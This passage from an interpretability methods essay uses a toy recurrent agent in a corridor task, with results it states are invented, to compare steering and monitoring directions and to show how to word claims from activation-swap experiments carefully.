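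The argument is correct for steering in familiar corridors. The extra part must have no effect in any state, at any strength, for as long as the researcher cares about the outcome. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove their equivalence result only for a linear approximation and leave the full nonlinear case to future work, so directions that match at low strength may not match at high strength, even on familiar inputs.

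Monitoring reads the agent's state, while steering changes it. A monitor that uses w measures a + b, and b can vary widely without affecting the agent. If a is always 1 or −1, and b varies independently with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2, a monitor based on v always gets the sign of a right, while one based on w gets it wrong 31% of the time. Steering tests can't detect this problem, so a direction intended for monitoring needs a separate test of reading accuracy.

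A network can start using a previously unused part of memory when it receives new inputs. It might use b only when a door is open, and steering tests with closed doors would never reveal this. In the table, w pushes the agent the wrong way when the door is open. Safety monitoring is therefore a hard case for the pragmatic view, because the situations that matter most may be ones the researchers couldn't test.

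Part of an edit may have no effect during the ten steps of an experiment but start to matter on the eleventh, much as h3 in the toy agent matters only from the next step.

Retraining can also lead the network to use b, which it had ignored, if b helps with the new task. An agent trained from another seed may use different coordinates in its memory, so neither v nor w can be expected to work without a new search.

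In this example, v works better for monitoring and in the new corridors, because w gives the wrong sign in both. In the longer corridors and the retrained agent, w still pushes the agent the right way, and further than v does. Someone who had only steered the agent in familiar corridors could not have predicted any of these differences.

### A remembered cue, worded in two ways

Suppose a recurrent agent has 128 numbers in memory and walks down a 12-step corridor. At the first step a light appears on the left or the right, and at the end the agent must turn toward that side. A tone always comes from the same side as the light. All the results below are invented.

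A researcher subtracts the average state in right-light episodes from the average state in left-light episodes at step 3 and calls the resulting direction v. On new corridors, v·h predicts the side of the light with 96% accuracy, and v has a high attribution for the turn. PCA proposes another direction, p, at about 70 degrees to v. The researcher then swaps parts of the state between left-light and right-light episodes at step 3:

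| What the researcher swapped | Turns reversed |
| --- | --- |
| The whole state | 94% |
| A four-dimensional subspace S that contains v and p | 92% |
| Everything except S | 5% |
| Only the component along v | 71% |
| Only the component along p | 68% |
| Only the component along a random direction (200 tried) | At most 2% |

At step 8, swapping the component along v reverses only 12% of turns.

A write-up in the usual style might read:

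> The agent stores the remembered light along v and reads it from there at the junction.

Every part of this sentence goes beyond the evidence. The agent might remember the tone instead of the light. The direction p does almost as well as v. And v has lost most of its effect by step 8, so the agent probably doesn't read the cue along v at the junction.

The same results support a longer statement:

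> In 12-step corridors, swapping a four-dimensional subspace S between left-cue and right-cue episodes at step 3 reversed 92% of turns, and swapping everything else reversed 5%. At that step, S carries most of the information that decides the turn. Swapping the direction v alone reversed 71% of turns, so v is a usable control, but so is a principal component at about 70 degrees to v, which reversed 68%. These tests do not show which of the two the agent normally uses, if either. By step 8, swapping v reversed only 12%. The light and the tone were always on the same side, so S may hold information about either. These conclusions assume that the swaps did not activate a pathway that the agent normally doesn't use. The experiments did not cover longer corridors or retrained agents.

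This makes a control claim for v and a subspace claim for S, but no direction or unit claim. It also gives the quantity measured, the edits, the known rivals and the main assumption, as the disclosure proposals recommend.

Further experiments could strengthen the claim. Episodes with the light and the tone on opposite sides would show which of them the agent remembers. To compare v with p, the researcher could swap only the part of v that is perpendicular to p, and then only the part of p that is perpendicular to v. If the first swap reversed few turns and the second reversed many, p would be the better candidate. The researcher could also check which of the two readings had the wrong sign before the agent's own mistakes. Following the edit from step 3 to the junction would show where the information goes after v stops working.
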